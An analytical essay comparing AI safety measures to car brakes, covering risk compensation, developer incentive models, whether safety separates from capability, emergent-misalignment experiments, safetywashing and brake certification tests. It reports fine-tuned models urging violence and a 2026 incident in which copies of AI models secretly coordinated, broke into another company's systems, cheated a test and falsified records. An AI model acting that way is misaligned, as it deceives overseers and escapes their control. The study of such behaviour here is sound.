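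NHTSA's research had found little evidence that drivers became more aggressive with anti-lock brakes, although people sometimes cite the brakes as proof of risk compensation and the figure for all fatal crashes looks like a full offset. Kahane and Dang could not explain why more cars ran off the road. The timing also counts against compensation. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the early 1990s and shrank after safety campaigns taught drivers to keep their foot on the pedal instead of pumping it. If compensation were the cause, we would expect the increase to grow as drivers learned what their brakes could do. Misuse of an unfamiliar device fits better, although it may not explain the remaining 9% increase.

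Drivers also gained little extra braking ability that they could use to go faster. In NHTSA's track tests, anti-lock brakes shortened stops by only 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete, and lengthened them by 28% on gravel. By the stopping-distance formula, a 5% shorter braking distance would raise a safe speed of 102 km/h to about 104 km/h.

### When drivers compensate

Electronic stability control, which automatically brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or slide, produced a much larger benefit. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared versions of 59 car models and 54 light truck models (pickups, SUVs and vans) from the years just before and just after they received it. Fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 38% in cars and 56% in light trucks.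 Fatal crashes in which the driver was at fault and hit another vehicle fell by 16% in both. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in 2015.

These figures come from real crashes, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took because they felt safer. Kahane found no significant effect on pedestrian and cyclist deaths, so there is no clear sign that drivers put them in more danger.

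One likely reason is that drivers often don't realize that stability control has stepped in, as Kahane notes. People can't easily take advantage of protection they don't notice, and they also need a way to turn it into something they want. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes tested drivers in a simulator where they could undo a change in risk by driving differently, and on some behaviors they overcompensated. Someone driving to the shops in a car with stability control may lack both the knowledge and the motive of a taxi driver who knows the brakes well and earns more by arriving sooner.

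This pattern suggests that AI developers will compensate for added safety more than ordinary drivers do. A developer knows about its safeguards because it builds and tests them, and it can earn a lot by releasing a stronger model. Anthropic deliberately compensated in this way when it relied on new safeguards to release Fable 5 to the public. Nobody has measured how much the wider release offset the added protection.

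The NHTSA studies also can't detect whether people compensate for safer cars by driving further, because they compare types of crash with each other. Twice as much driving would roughly double both types of crash and leave the ratio between them unchanged. This kind of compensation matters for AI because a safeguard could make each use of a model safer but lead to many more uses.

### What happens when the faster driver makes a mistake

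Suppose better brakes let a driver go from 78 to 102 km/h with 100 metres of visible road. In both cases the car can just stop in time if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, so the margin is the same. But kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. If the car hits something before the driver brakes, it does so with (102/78)², or about 1.7, times as much energy at the higher speed.

A slow reaction increases the difference. The table compares four drivers who meet an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The weak brakes slow the car at 3.5 m/s² and the strong ones at 7 m/s².

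| Brakes and speed | Reaction of 1.5 s | Reaction of 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 78 km/h | Just stops | Hits at 54 km/h |
| Strong, 78 km/h | Stops with 34 m to spare | Just stops |
| Strong, 90 km/h | Stops with 18 m to spare | Hits at 60 km/h |
| Strong, 102 km/h | Just stops | Hits at 88 km/h |

A driver who gets strong brakes and stays at 78 km/h can survive a lapse that would have caused a crash before. In the same lapse, a driver who speeds up to 102 km/h hits the obstacle with more than two and a half times the energy of the car with weak brakes. A driver who goes 90 km/h, halfway between the two speeds, can take up to 2.2 seconds to react and still stop in time. This driver will crash less often than with weak brakes, but a crash after a 3-second reaction will be slightly worse.

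For AI, the equivalent of a driver's slow reaction is a safeguard that works less well than its developer thought, or a danger that people notice late. A developer that has used all its added safety to deploy a more powerful model will do more damage when this happens, even if it kept the known risk constant.

### When more safety work means more risk

The economist Philip Trammell used a small mathematical model to work out when compensation should be full or more than full. The model has one AI developer, who is not assumed to be careless or badly informed.

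 It chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. *S* is the amount of safety work, which other people have already done. The probability that the AI causes no catastrophe is

*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. If there is a catastrophe, the developer's payoff is 0. If there isn't, its payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximizes

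*e*^(−*C*/*S*) (*C* + *k*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives 1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 0, so the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, AI is too dangerous to be worth deploying, and the developer chooses *C* = 0. Substituting its choice back into the first formula gives the probability of survival:

*P* = *e*^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

If *k* is 0, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. The probability of survival is then *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, however much safety work people do, which is a full offset. If *k* is positive, as it would be for almost everyone, survival becomes less likely as *S* rises above *k*, so the offset is more than full. Safety work makes survival more likely only if *k* is negative.

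This happens because risk in this model depends on the ratio of *C* to *S*, so total risk rises whenever capability grows by a larger proportion than safety work. With *k* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 leads the developer to triple *C*, from 1 to 3. This is the right choice by the developer's own standards, because the greater benefits outweigh the added risk.

The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the formula for survival. With *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, the probability of survival when *k* is 0 stays at two thirds instead of 37%, but added capability still fully offsets the added safety. The assumption that the developer's benefit grows in proportion to capability, without limit, matters more. The table shows what happens with *k* = 1 if the developer can't usefully go beyond *C* = 3.

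| Safety work *S* | *C* with no limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

With a limit, safety work first makes things worse and then much better. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led people to start flying, while later ones mostly made flying safer, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly. In the American racing series NASCAR, by contrast, a little more speed can win the race, and the evidence for risk compensation there is especially strong.

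In this model, a safety improvement raises total risk if the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, fear of a catastrophe is keeping the developer well below the capability it would otherwise choose, and the improvement helps at high levels of capability as well as low ones. Safety work that protects only the systems a company was going to release anyway doesn't give it a reason to release stronger ones.

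Overconfidence makes the result worse. If the developer believes there has been twice as much safety work as there really has, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, the probability of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

Compensation also takes time. A company needs months to train and release a stronger model, and until then a new safeguard makes its existing models safer with nothing to offset the gain. Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI, and thinks it usually offsets only part of the safety gain.

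### Rivals who spend a safety breakthrough

Competition gives developers another reason to trade added safety for better performance. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built a web app for exploring a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In this safety-performance tradeoff model, a company can make its AI perform better by accepting more risk. In the group's hypothetical example, a breakthrough makes it cheap to align many AI systems, and every company learns about it, yet a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

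An invented example shows how this could happen. Two companies can each sell a cautious system or a bold one. The company with the better-performing system wins a market worth 100, and if both sell the same kind, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's system is used. If it causes a disaster, neither company gets the 100 and each loses 200. The breakthrough cuts the risk of disaster from either kind of system by three quarters.

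| | Before the breakthrough | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster, cautious system | 10% | 2.5% |
| Risk of disaster, bold system | 40% | 10% |
| Each company's expected payoff if both are cautious | 25 | 43.75 |
| Payoff to one that switches to bold alone | −20 | 70 |
| Each company's expected payoff if both are bold | −50 | 25 |

Before the breakthrough, a company that expects its rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too, and the risk is then 10%. Afterwards, each company does better with the bold system whatever the other does. Both choose it, so the risk is still 10% and neither company earns more than before, though customers get a better product. If a rule banned the bold system, the risk would fall to 2.5% and both companies would be better off.

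The outcome changes if companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where better performance is too expensive to pursue. They then can't use the breakthrough to increase performance, so its whole effect is to lower risk. A modest safety improvement may therefore help most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. With more cautious companies, it may take a large improvement to reduce the risk at all.

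Extra speed could more than cancel the added safety, but Modeling Cooperation is less worried about this than Trammell's model might suggest. In Modeling Cooperation's model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the competition has a particular mathematical form, which the group considers highly unlikely in practice. Trammell gets the same result without any competition, but only by assuming that added capability is worth a great deal to the developer. Neither model has been fitted to data on AI companies, so they are more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting the size of the effect.

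Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect, since developers can spend it on safety or performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write the odds of avoiding a disaster as

*s* = *A X*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*), with *p* = *B X*ₚ^*β*

Here *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power spent on safety and performance, *p* is performance, and *θ* measures how much harder better performance makes safety. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. Multiplying both *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ by *c* multiplies the odds of safety by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 1.5, doubling both multiplies the odds by about 0.84, so the developer spends twice as much on safety and ends up less safe. If *θ* were below 1, the same doubling would make the developer safer. For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety exactly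 when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule can also lead one company to leave safety work to another. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, because the company does less safety work instead of going faster. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for settings such as hospitals.

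In the simplest version of the model, customers pay only for safety. The developer brings the system to a safety level *x*, and the specialist raises it to *y*. Suppose they split the revenue so that each receives *y*, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer's profit is then *y* − *x*², and the specialist's is *y* − (*y* − *x*)². Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the system reaches a safety level of 1.

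Suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop working on safety altogether, because the specialist will have to make up the difference.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
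| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, any requirement between 0.75 and 1 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. Strong enough requirements on both companies make it safer and raise both companies' profits, because each can rely on the other to do its share. In the full model, the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue, and Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone still make the product less safe in a wide range of settings.

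This is an argument for putting rules on developers as well as specialists. It also assumes that the developer can get away with doing nothing, which would be less attractive if the specialist could easily switch to a safer supplier.

### Who bears the crash

A driver who speeds up risks dying in a crash. An AI developer can lose money, its reputation or, in the worst case, everything, but a disaster would mostly harm outsiders. Jensen and colleagues point out that developers who don't bear the full risk of misalignment may put less into safety and more into performance.

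Suppose a developer going at speed *v* gains a benefit of 20*v* − *v*² and causes expected harm of *v*². If the developer bore all the harm, it would choose a speed of 5, where going slightly faster would add as much harm as benefit. If it bore only a tenth, it would choose about 9.1. Expected harm would rise from 25 to about 83, and outsiders would bear nine-tenths of it.

If a safety measure halves the harm at every speed, the developer that bears all the harm speeds up to about 6.7. Harm falls only from 25 to 22, because the added speed offsets 78% of the benefit. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm speeds up to about 9.5, which offsets only 10% of the benefit, and harm falls from 83 to 45. Safety measures therefore help more when the developer is careless, because it has little speed left to gain. Modeling Cooperation describes the same odd result. The careless developer's AI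 still does twice as much harm as the careful developer's.

The example leaves out benefits to outsiders. If a developer's AI cures diseases but the developer collects only a small part of what the cures are worth, it may have too little reason to go fast, as critics of regulation fear. Whether the developer goes too fast depends on whether it ignores more of the harm or more of the benefit.

Safety equipment can benefit people other than the buyer. Matthes (2010) found in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and stability control reduce the damage in crashes that other drivers cause. Car buyers have little reason to pay for that benefit, so without regulation they would probably buy too little of this equipment. The same is likely true of AI safeguards that mainly protect people other than the developer's customers.

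### Whether safety work also spreads caution

One reader of Trammell's model doubted that it describes AI today. The reader argued that compensation requires meaningful restraint, and that most developers may already be going about as fast as they can. Gray Swan's finding that companies sell models that cheat in more than half of its test runs supports the reader's view, while Anthropic's initial refusal to release Mythos Preview to the public counts against it. Trammell agreed that there is little restraint at present, but expects more once AI systems offer enormous benefits along with serious danger, which would make compensation a larger problem when safety matters most.

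The reader also argued that safety work, besides making systems safer, helps rival developers agree on how large the risks are and how much each measure reduces them. If ten developers are holding back and one wrongly believes the danger is small, it will go ahead, and the caution of the other nine won't help much. Research that corrects that developer's mistake could prevent a disaster without giving anyone a reason to speed up. The reader thought this was true of much technical safety work, not only of tests designed to measure danger.

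Another reader suspected that developers and safety researchers differ mainly in how dangerous they think AI is, not in how much danger they would accept. If so, better evidence could bring them closer together. Trammell thought that they also differ in what they value, such as how much they care about future generations. Evidence won't remove those differences or make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but liability or a limit on capability might address that harm.

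A shared understanding of the risks also has to be accurate. Evidence that a model is dangerous will slow down developers who believe it, but a reassuring result may lead all of them to speed up at once. If that result is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

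## Whether safety can be separated from capability

In Trammell's model, safety work and capability are separate quantities, so one can grow while the other stays the same. This is nearly true of cars. An engineer can design a better brake without redesigning the engine. A mechanic can fit it in an afternoon and replace it later, and an inspector can test it on rollers without taking the car on the road. The brake also works equally well whether or not the driver is on the right road.

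Even in cars, the brakes aren't completely separate from the motor. An electric car slows down partly by running its motor as a generator, so the motor is also a brake. But the car also has friction brakes, which will stop it if the motor fails.

If AI safety could be separated from capability in this way, a company could build a model first and make it safe afterwards. A government could require the same protection on every model, and researchers could work on safety without making AI more powerful. How far any of this is possible depends on the kind of safety measure.

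### Which safety measures are add-ons

Safeguards come closest to brakes because a developer can change them without changing the model. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back after the US government's order by training a new classifier rather than a new model. Limits on access are also separate from the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that a company might let a coding agent read the whole internet but write only to a short list of sites. The company could then change that list without changing the agent.

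Other measures change the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some have tried to remove dangerous knowledge. DeepMind's paper describes such removal as technically elusive and warns that it may also damage useful abilities. A model without knowledge of viruses, for example, can't help design a vaccine. Alignment also changes the model itself, because training produces a model's aims and abilities in the same network, with no separate component that an engineer could replace.

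| Measure | Separate from the model? | Does it work if the model is misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on who has access, or on what the model can reach | Yes | Yes, unless the model gets around it |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, for the material it covers |
| Monitor with a shutdown switch | Yes | Yes, if it catches the problem in time |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | No | Yes, against uses that need that knowledge |
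| Training to refuse harmful requests | No | Not reliably |
| Alignment | No | No, because alignment is what has failed |

Even a separate safeguard may not work in every situation. DeepMind's paper points out that if an AI driver is steering towards a wall, cutting it off isn't enough, because something else then has to drive. A weaker, more trusted system could take over, but it may not be able to handle a situation the stronger one created. A shutdown switch is therefore much like a brake for a chatbot, but much less so for an AI system that runs a power grid.

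Monitors also depend on capability in a way that brakes don't depend on engines. Only AI models can read the output of other AI models at the necessary scale, and a very capable model may need a very capable monitor. That monitor could itself be misaligned and fail to report bad behavior. DeepMind suggests using the previous generation of AI to judge the next, once developers have aligned the previous one. It also suggests planting examples of bad behavior to check that the monitor flags them. A company can add a monitor separately, but the monitor's quality comes partly from the research that made the monitored model powerful.

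An opinion piece in Fair Observer argues that no AI safeguard can be a true add-on. A guardrail on California's Highway 1 doesn't affect a car until the car hits it, but the piece compares an AI system to water, which flows around barriers. It concludes that with any set of added rules, "either they won't work, or the AI won't work." The safeguards on Fable 5 are a counterexample because they didn't affect most sessions, although the argument was nearly right for biologists and chemists at launch.

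### Stopping and steering

In April 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, described AI as a very fast car with no steering wheel. Okic reports in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* that Hinton told a conference in Geneva that a car without a brake is in trouble on a hill, and one without a steering wheel is in even more trouble. He wanted regulation to provide the steering.

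Brakes limit the harm a car can do, but the driver also needs steering to get where they want to go. In AI, filters and shutdown switches are like brakes, because they can only stop a system from doing something. Alignment is closer to steering, because it concerns what the system is trying to do.

Alignment can also do part of what a brake does. DeepMind's paper defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it, and stopping when told to is one form of such cooperation. Developers would have to train corrigibility into the model like any other disposition. Corrigibility may also conflict with what customers want, since a system that keeps its users informed and in control may check in more often than they would like.

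Hinton's distinction helps explain why alignment is hard to separate from usefulness. Nobody would buy a car that couldn't turn, and few people would pay for an AI system that ignored their instructions. A company that improves a model's steering therefore has a better product, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. But changing one of an AI model's dispositions can alter others, whereas replacing a car's steering wheel doesn't alter its engine.

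### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When they asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In the car analogy, it is like retuning an engine and finding that the car now swerves at pedestrians. A copy trained on secure code did not show the effect.

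How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's group had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the other copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two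 of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on a wider range of training data, 13 datasets in all, including bad financial advice and wrong mathematics as well as insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. If a model behaved badly at a rate *r*₀ before the training and *r*₁ after it, they defined the shift as

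Δ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. A rise from 20% to 60% is half the possible increase, so its shift is 0.5. The researchers also tested the models' abilities in science, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
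| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

These models are all much smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently vulnerable, and the shift had no clear relation to size. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Domingues and colleagues also found no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code, averaged over their models. Small models seem to resist that dataset but not some others. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may only mean that the training method changed little of the model because of its unusual architecture.

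The last column matters most for separability. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B became clearly more misaligned while their test scores rose slightly. If a model can lose alignment and keep its capability, the two can't be the same thing. The ability tests may have missed some damage, since all three models also gave more incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded from the misalignment rates. Still, the experiments suggest that a model's dispositions are linked more tightly to each other than to its capability, so a developer who changes one disposition may change several others.

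### How far the effects come apart

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned the task before they became misaligned. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. A test of this size can miss a small change, however, so finding no significant misalignment doesn't show that there was none.

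In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned a narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They found no strong examples. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model whose training stops early has usually not learned the task quite as well. Learning the last part of the task may reduce alignment the most.

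Researchers have also tried to separate the effects inside the model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and particular directions in the space of those lists correspond to particular traits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one small set of directions throughout the narrow training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equally large random set left them at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to an untouched model made it misaligned.

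The timing of a safety correction seems to matter. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the trained model's internal activations towards honesty while it was running. Its score on an honesty test rose above its original level, but it still gave misaligned answers at least 20.8% of the time. A correction applied after training can therefore repair one disposition while leaving much of the other damage in place.

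More generally, further training can undo a model's safety training.

### Whether safety tests measure capability

Even if safety and capability can be separated, tests may fail to distinguish them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using a standard method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test, using a correlation that runs from −100% (the reverse order) to 100% (the same order).

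| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
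| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety tests mostly tracked capability. One of these was GPQA, which Huang and colleagues used to measure the ability that models lost through safety training. Ren and colleagues counted it as a safety test because it was created to help study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A company could train a larger model and present its better scores on GPQA and TruthfulQA as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

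Sometimes the choice of measure creates the link between safety and capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards being right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. The correlation was only 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

A correlation between models from different companies could have other causes, such as the richest companies spending the most on both capability and safety. That can't explain all of it, because TruthfulQA also had a correlation of 69.7% among models that had not had chat training. But the study can't show that it's impossible to improve truthfulness without improving capability. Domingues and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether the two can change separately, because it compares each model with its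 own earlier version. The models that Ren and colleagues ranked are also long out of date.

The negative correlations show that safety doesn't always improve with capability. The more capable models gave users more flattering answers and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that making models larger won't solve, and that they report how strongly any new safety test correlates with capability.

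### Capability externalities

Safety research can also make models more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this a capabilities externality. Suppose two methods raise a model's score on a safety test by the same amount, but one also makes the model better at everything else. The more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it, even though both models have the same safety score.

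One of their examples is training a model on people's preferences, which can also make it more capable because people prefer cleverer answers. Another is truthfulness, since a model can become more truthful by knowing more. They advise researchers to work on honesty or calibration instead. Greater capability can also improve safety. A system that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't reverse.

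Hendrycks and Mazeika give anomaly detection as an example of more separable work. An anomaly detector notices unusual inputs or behavior and can alert an operator. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but researchers have also improved anomaly detection without raising accuracy much. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure the effects on both safety and capability in every safety paper, and aim to improve the ratio of safety to capability.

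The ratio of safety to capability can't be taken literally, because it depends on where each scale starts. If a method raises safety from 50 to 60 and capability from 50 to 58, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.03. If every safety score were 100 points higher, the same improvement would lower the ratio from 3 to 2.76. Reporting the two changes separately avoids this problem, but someone still has to judge whether the safety gain is worth the added capability.

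Some researchers object that they need very capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are already making AI more capable, so safety researchers can wait and study the resulting models.

### Whether alignment research is capability research

Critch goes further and argues that progress on safety and alignment almost always brings powerful AI sooner. A company that learns to make a model do what people want will almost immediately use the method to sell products and build better tools for its own staff. An obedient coding assistant will help build an unsafe AI system if its user asks. Methods for understanding how a model works also help developers improve it.

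Critch advises considering who will use a result and for what, but doesn't conclude that this research is bad or that faster is always worse. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. One reader replied that if an obedient AI helps someone do harm, alignment has succeeded and something else has failed. The reply is fair about the word "alignment", but it doesn't affect Critch's claim about speed. InstructGPT is good evidence for that claim, at least for training that makes a model follow instructions better.

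Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the link between safety and capability is more than commercial. He expects the inside of a modern AI model to be a mess of shortcuts and coincidences that happen to work. To aim such a system reliably, people would have to understand the mess and untangle it. The same work would show how to make the system more powerful, because a tangled system is inefficient and its parts interfere with each other. Soares also guesses that the large capability gains would come first, leaving alignment always behind, because it is easier to see that a system is doing something stupid than to see what goals it is ultimately pursuing.

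This is a prediction, and the experiment with internal directions is a small piece of evidence against it. Researchers used what they learned about the inside of a model to prevent misalignment. The model's answers also became more coherent, but the method seems to have undone damage from the narrow training rather than added a new ability. Soares could answer that finding a few directions is far from understanding how a model thinks, and that deeper understanding would have more uses.

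The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes the boldest claim, that "alignment research is simply capabilities research." His *AI Alignment is the Default* responds to *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spend a cautious decade solving alignment. Decker thinks a period set aside for alignment makes little sense, because the two kinds of research are the same. He compares AI to aircraft. Engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash, but they find metal fatigue in an engine, start inspecting engines for it, and move on to the next fault. Decker says developers will fix AI in the same way, and that an aligned AI "is simply a capable one."

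Scott Alexander answered on the blog Astral Codex Ten by asking whether this would work on Decker, a fictional character enslaved by slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. The demons plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are, and expect to beat any new problems out of the copies as they appear. Decker would obey while he was weak and rebel once the beatings no longer worked. An aircraft can't do this because it has no preferences about whether engineers fix it.

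Alexander argues that AI can be more like Decker than like an aircraft, citing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models, which should have been working separately, set up a shared message board and planned how to cheat on a test. Some falsified records of what they had done. At least one of the models had been through OpenAI's alignment training. Alexander doesn't treat the incident as proof that the models are treacherous in general, and he mentions research suggesting that this kind of misbehavior doesn't immediately spread to unrelated settings. He concludes that AI lies somewhere between aircraft and people.

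This answer is a stronger objection to Decker's method of fixing faults one at a time than to the claim that the two kinds of research are the same. Decker is right that developers use many of the same techniques for both. But the agents at Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into another company's systems, and their skill made the misbehavior worse. Those agents, and the models that lost alignment but kept their abilities, are evidence against the idea that an aligned AI is simply a capable one. One of Decker's readers added that training a model to behave well may change its aims or only teach it what its trainers expect, and that nobody can yet tell which has happened.

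### Making safe designs cost less

DeepMind's paper accepts that safety and performance are often linked, and treats this as a design problem in which developers choose among designs that trade one for the other. For example, an agent that asks before making an expensive purchase is safer than one that doesn't, but slower to use. The paper recommends measuring such trade-offs on realistic tasks and then improving the safer design to reduce the loss in performance.

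Suppose one design scores 90 for performance and 40 for safety, while another scores 70 and 80. A company that chooses the safer one gives up 20 points of performance. If researchers raise its performance to 85, the company gives up only 5. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, those researchers have done capability work. But they have made the safer design easier to choose without raising the highest performance available, which is still 90. This is the strongest argument for safety research that increases capability, and it stops applying once the safer design outperforms the other.

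Some choices improve both safety and capability. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer solve harder problems, and people can read the reasoning to look for signs of misbehavior. This overlap may not last, because models might do better still with internal reasoning that nobody can read. Developers would then have to give up some capability to keep the reasoning readable, which would be a form of alignment tax.

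The paper also proposes filtering a model's training data to remove predictions that AI will turn against people, since a model trained on many of them may come to behave as predicted. But this might also make the model less capable of helping with alignment research, which needs a good understanding of how AI could go wrong. The paper suggests training a special version for researchers, under heavier protection.

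### Why entanglement cuts both ways

Entanglement is partly good news for supporters of the brakes analogy. If making a model safer also makes it more useful, companies will do it without being ordered to, and safety will lead directly to more capability and wider deployment. This connection is even stronger than the one in the analogy, because better brakes only let a driver use the engine the car already has, while some alignment work makes the model itself more capable.

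When safety work also raises capability, it no longer resembles a driver fitting better brakes and then deciding how fast to go. It is more like fitting brakes that come attached to a more powerful engine. Suppose a car with weak brakes can just stop from 78 km/h within 100 metres. If its braking improves by 10% and its driver also goes 10% faster, it needs 110 metres. To stop within 100 metres at the new speed, its braking would have to improve by more than a quarter. Safety work that raises capability equally fast may therefore leave people less safe, unless they limit how they use the result.

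A company can restrict who uses a new model and for what, just as a driver with a powerful engine can choose to go slowly. These restrictions are separate from alignment, so they matter most when alignment work also makes models much more capable. Separate safeguards are also better suited to regulation. A government can require every company to run a monitor and can inspect the monitor. Because alignment isn't a separate part of a model, a government can only set standards for how the whole model behaves, which each new model has to meet.

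## Whether AI safety can be tested as brakes are

A standard for how a whole AI model behaves is useful only if someone can check that the model meets it, as people routinely do for brakes.

### How brakes are certified

New cars and light trucks in the United States have to meet a federal brake standard, FMVSS 135. The main test in eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* is simple. A driver takes the car to 100 km/h and brakes as hard as possible, six times. The car passes if at least one stop takes no more than 70 metres, measured from the moment the driver presses the pedal.

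Other tests put the brakes under more strain. To heat them, the driver slows from 120 to 60 km/h fifteen times, once every 45 seconds, and then immediately makes two full stops. Testers also disable parts of the system one at a time.

| Condition of the brakes | Longest stop allowed from 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Working normally | 70 m |
| Engine off | 70 m |
| Anti-lock system failed | 85 m |
| Hot from repeated use | 89 m |
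| Automatic balancing between wheels failed | 110 m |
| One hydraulic circuit or the power assistance failed | 168 m |

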